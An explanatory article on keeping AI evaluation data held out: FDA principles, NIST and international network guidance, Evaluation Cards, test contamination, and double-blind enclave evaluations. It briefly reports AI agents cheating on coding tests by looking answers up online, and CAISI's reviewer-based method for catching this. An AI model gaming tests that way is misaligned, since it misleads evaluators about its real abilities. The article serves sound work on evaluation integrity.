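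The principle concerns separating training data from test data, and none of the ten principles covers repeated use of a test set. A manufacturer could keep the two sets separate and still use the test set 30 times to select the best version, as in the FDA researchers' simulations. The three regulators wrote the principles as a foundation for more detailed work, including by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum.

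### What evaluators of language models recommend

In the United States, NIST has drafted voluntary guidance, AI 800-2, for automated tests of language models. NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Government bodies from nine countries and the European Union then drew on the draft for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, published in July.

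The Network's most specific advice on held-out data concerns elicitation. It calls trying out prompts and settings on the data for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and recommends three sets with no items in common:

| Set | Suggested size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 items | Trying things by hand and reading the model's answers |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the items | Choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the method |
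| Evaluation | 20–30% of the items | The final reported run, after tuning has finished |

If the company used these percentages, its evaluation set would contain only 60 to 90 of its 300 requests, which would make the 3.5% requirement difficult or impossible to meet. A classifier that missed none of 60 requests would still have an upper limit of about 4.9%, so it couldn't pass. With 90 requests it could pass only by missing none, which a classifier with a true miss rate of 2% would do about 16% of the time. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

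The company's test also falls outside the document's scope. The Network wrote mainly about capability tests, which measure what a model can do, and left out tests of safeguards such as filters and the interpretation of results. The document therefore sets no limit on how many models an evaluator may test on one evaluation set, and it doesn't explain what a second result on that set would show.

### Debugging and reruns

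The Network recommends starting with small runs to check that the software works, then alternating debugging runs with larger ones until the evaluator is ready for the full run. Evaluators should keep complete logs and label each run as debugging, development or final. The labels would help readers check whether an evaluator had already run the "final" items during debugging. The safest way to prevent this is to take debugging items from the exploratory or tuning set.

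The exploratory set also serves as a rough check that the model is running correctly. A provider may run a model with compressed parameters or faulty settings, which makes it perform worse. The Network suggests comparing results on the exploratory set with published scores and investigating large differences. With five items, this comparison will catch only severe faults. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on five random questions has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. If the evaluator had earlier outputs from the model, comparing new outputs with them, as in a parity check, would be more sensitive.

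If a problem appears in the full evaluation, the evaluator should record it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and document any changes. The Network recommends reading transcripts, "particularly transcripts of failed runs or anomalous outputs". Focusing on these transcripts can bias the score upward, as can the company's review of only the recorded misses.

The effect of an inflated score depends on the test. In a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a slightly inflated score errs on the side of caution because it makes the model look more dangerous. An inflated score for the company's classifier makes it seem to miss fewer requests than it does.

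The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, also checks successful attempts for cheating, such as an agent finding the answer to a coding task online. In one of its methods, CAISI gives an automated reviewer the intended solution and asks it to flag successful attempts that used a different approach. People then check the flagged transcripts. CAISI suggests that evaluators discard cheating attempts if they are rare, or count them as failures if they are common.

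The Network also notes that a stricter European standard, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A replay can help demonstrate reproducibility but not external validity, which means that the result holds in real-world conditions.

### Reporting what happened to the data

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) proposed a common format for published evaluations in *Evaluation Cards*. They reviewed 52 papers, collected 730 recommendations and grouped them by stage of evaluation. The stage before the test runs includes a group called "Splits & holdouts", alongside pilot tests and precautions against contamination. A later stage includes maintenance and further use of the data.

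The published cards contain less than this framework. Reuel and colleagues expected long forms to put people off, so they omitted items that evaluators rarely publish. They left decisions such as pre-run commitments, pilot runs and mid-run changes to other records, including preregistrations. Evaluators can also leave fields blank. Readers might therefore see a score on a card without learning that the evaluator had used the same items in a pilot run, unless a linked record mentioned it.

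The word "split" can also mislead readers of these cards. Where the format organises scores, it means a subject area within a benchmark, such as algebra in a mathematics test, so a score for a split doesn't imply that anyone kept those questions out of development.

Reuel and colleagues applied the format to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed for reproduction was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases.

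When scores differ, readers often can't tell whether the model, the settings or the questions caused the difference, and many reports lack the details needed to rerun the test exactly. An outside rerun would still be useful because it could reveal why the scores differ.

### When testing gives away the questions

A manufacturer can test a detection algorithm on its own computers without showing the scans to anyone else. Many language models, however, are available only as an online service, so the evaluator has to send every question to the developer's servers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer receives these questions as plain text. The developer could later train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce this risk, but the evaluator has to trust the developer to follow them.

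Reusing a test question becomes a problem when a later version of the model has trained on a stored copy of it. The model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, so the original answer is unaffected. If an evaluator runs the same set after every update, each run gives the developer another chance to store the questions. The evaluator may never learn that a model trained on them, because a higher score on old questions looks like an improvement in ability.

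Contamination of this kind is common. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. They also cite a 2026 study by Schaeffer and colleagues that found contamination raised scores more as the amount of contamination and the size of the model increased.

If the company had tested the rival classifier through its developer's online service, the developer would now have all 300 requests. The first result would still be valid, because the requests were new to the rival at the time. But the company could no longer assume that they would be new to the rival's next version. It would also have reason not to send its 600 new requests to that service until it had a decision to make.

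Models that can search the web may look up a public benchmark's answers during the test. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations offline, but in cyber evaluations it lets models install software and visit approved sites. It had previously allowed internet access on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and learned from other evaluators' published transcripts that they had not. Scores on the same tasks can therefore be hard to compare when organisations run them under different conditions.

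Publishing transcripts made that discovery possible, but it also reveals test questions to anyone who trains models. NIST suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping a held-out set private.

### A double-blind test

Evaluators could avoid sending questions to a developer by running the model themselves, but developers rarely let outsiders copy the parameters of their best models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (August 2026), Isaac, Messing and Lum announced a test in which evaluators didn't have to hand over their questions and the developer didn't have to hand over the model's parameters. Google DeepMind supplied a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it on unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's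 AI Safety Institute then tested the model on its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

The model and the prompts met inside a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One party starts the enclave. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other special access.
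2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running. Each side checks this against software whose code it trusts.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts. Both also submit the code they need.
4. Either side may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can call only approved functions that cannot send data out of the enclave.
5. The test runs after both sides have approved the code. The enclave sends summary results to the evaluator and then closes.

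Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's parameters, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a nonprofit, developed the software that coordinated the test. An earlier trial with Anthropic and the British AISI in 2024 used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset, both public.

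The secrecy still depends on trust. Trask and colleagues explain that a cloud provider and a hardware manufacturer could break it by working together, and that it also fails if the chips' secret keys leak. In this pilot, Google was both the model's developer, with the strongest interest in seeing the prompts, and the cloud provider, so it would have needed only a hardware manufacturer's help to see them. An independent cloud provider would have made collusion harder.

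NIST has started a programme in which it acts as custodian of the test data. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme tests models on hidden data in a closed environment, beginning with models that interpret images. Developers and evaluators then need to trust each other less, but both have to trust NIST with the test.

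### What secret prompts leave open

Encryption keeps prompts hidden, but they can still be a poor sample of real requests, and their answers can still be graded wrongly. MLCommons warns that a good result on its AILuminate benchmark, the source of AVERI's prompts, does not mean a model is safe. Experts, not real users, wrote the prompts, and results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and with errors in automatic grading.

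Encrypting the prompts also doesn't stop a developer from choosing the luckiest version. Trask and colleagues write that one AI company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published only the best score. The same thing could happen with encrypted prompts if the developer learned each version's result. Suppose a company tested 27 classifiers on its 300 secret requests, and each had a true miss rate of 3.5%. If their misses were unrelated, the chance that at least one met the 3.5% requirement would be about 73%, even though nobody had read the requests.

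Secrecy can also make faults harder to find. If the evaluator receives only summary results, nobody can check the transcripts for wrong grades or misunderstood questions. The evaluator would have to build those checks into the code it submits, or test the code beforehand on prompts that don't need protection.

The evaluator can't inspect the model that the developer uploads. To connect the score to the product that people use, the developer and evaluator would need to record a hash of the tested model's parameters and compare that model with the product. The claim that the two match is about implementation, and comparing their responses to ordinary, non-secret prompts could help support it.

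The table compares these approaches with how the company handled its first 300 requests. The FDA directly addresses the issue in the last column, while the other entries in that column are inferred from how each test works.

| Approach | Who holds the data | What developers learn | Record of reuse | What a reused set can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA conditions | The manufacturer's assessment team | Summary results only | A log of every access, including tests the FDA never saw | An accuracy claim, if the manufacturer shows that bias is small and reports new cases separately |
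| Evaluators' network | The evaluator | No general rule | Labels for each run, but no limit on uses | Comparisons between models, if none was tuned on the evaluation set |
| Double-blind pilot | The evaluator, with encryption during the test | What the evaluator reports, but no prompts or responses | The evaluator can count runs, since it has to approve the code | A score for a later version, if earlier scores did not guide its development |
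| The company's 300 requests | The company | The number of misses and the text of six requests | None | Parity checks and regression tests |
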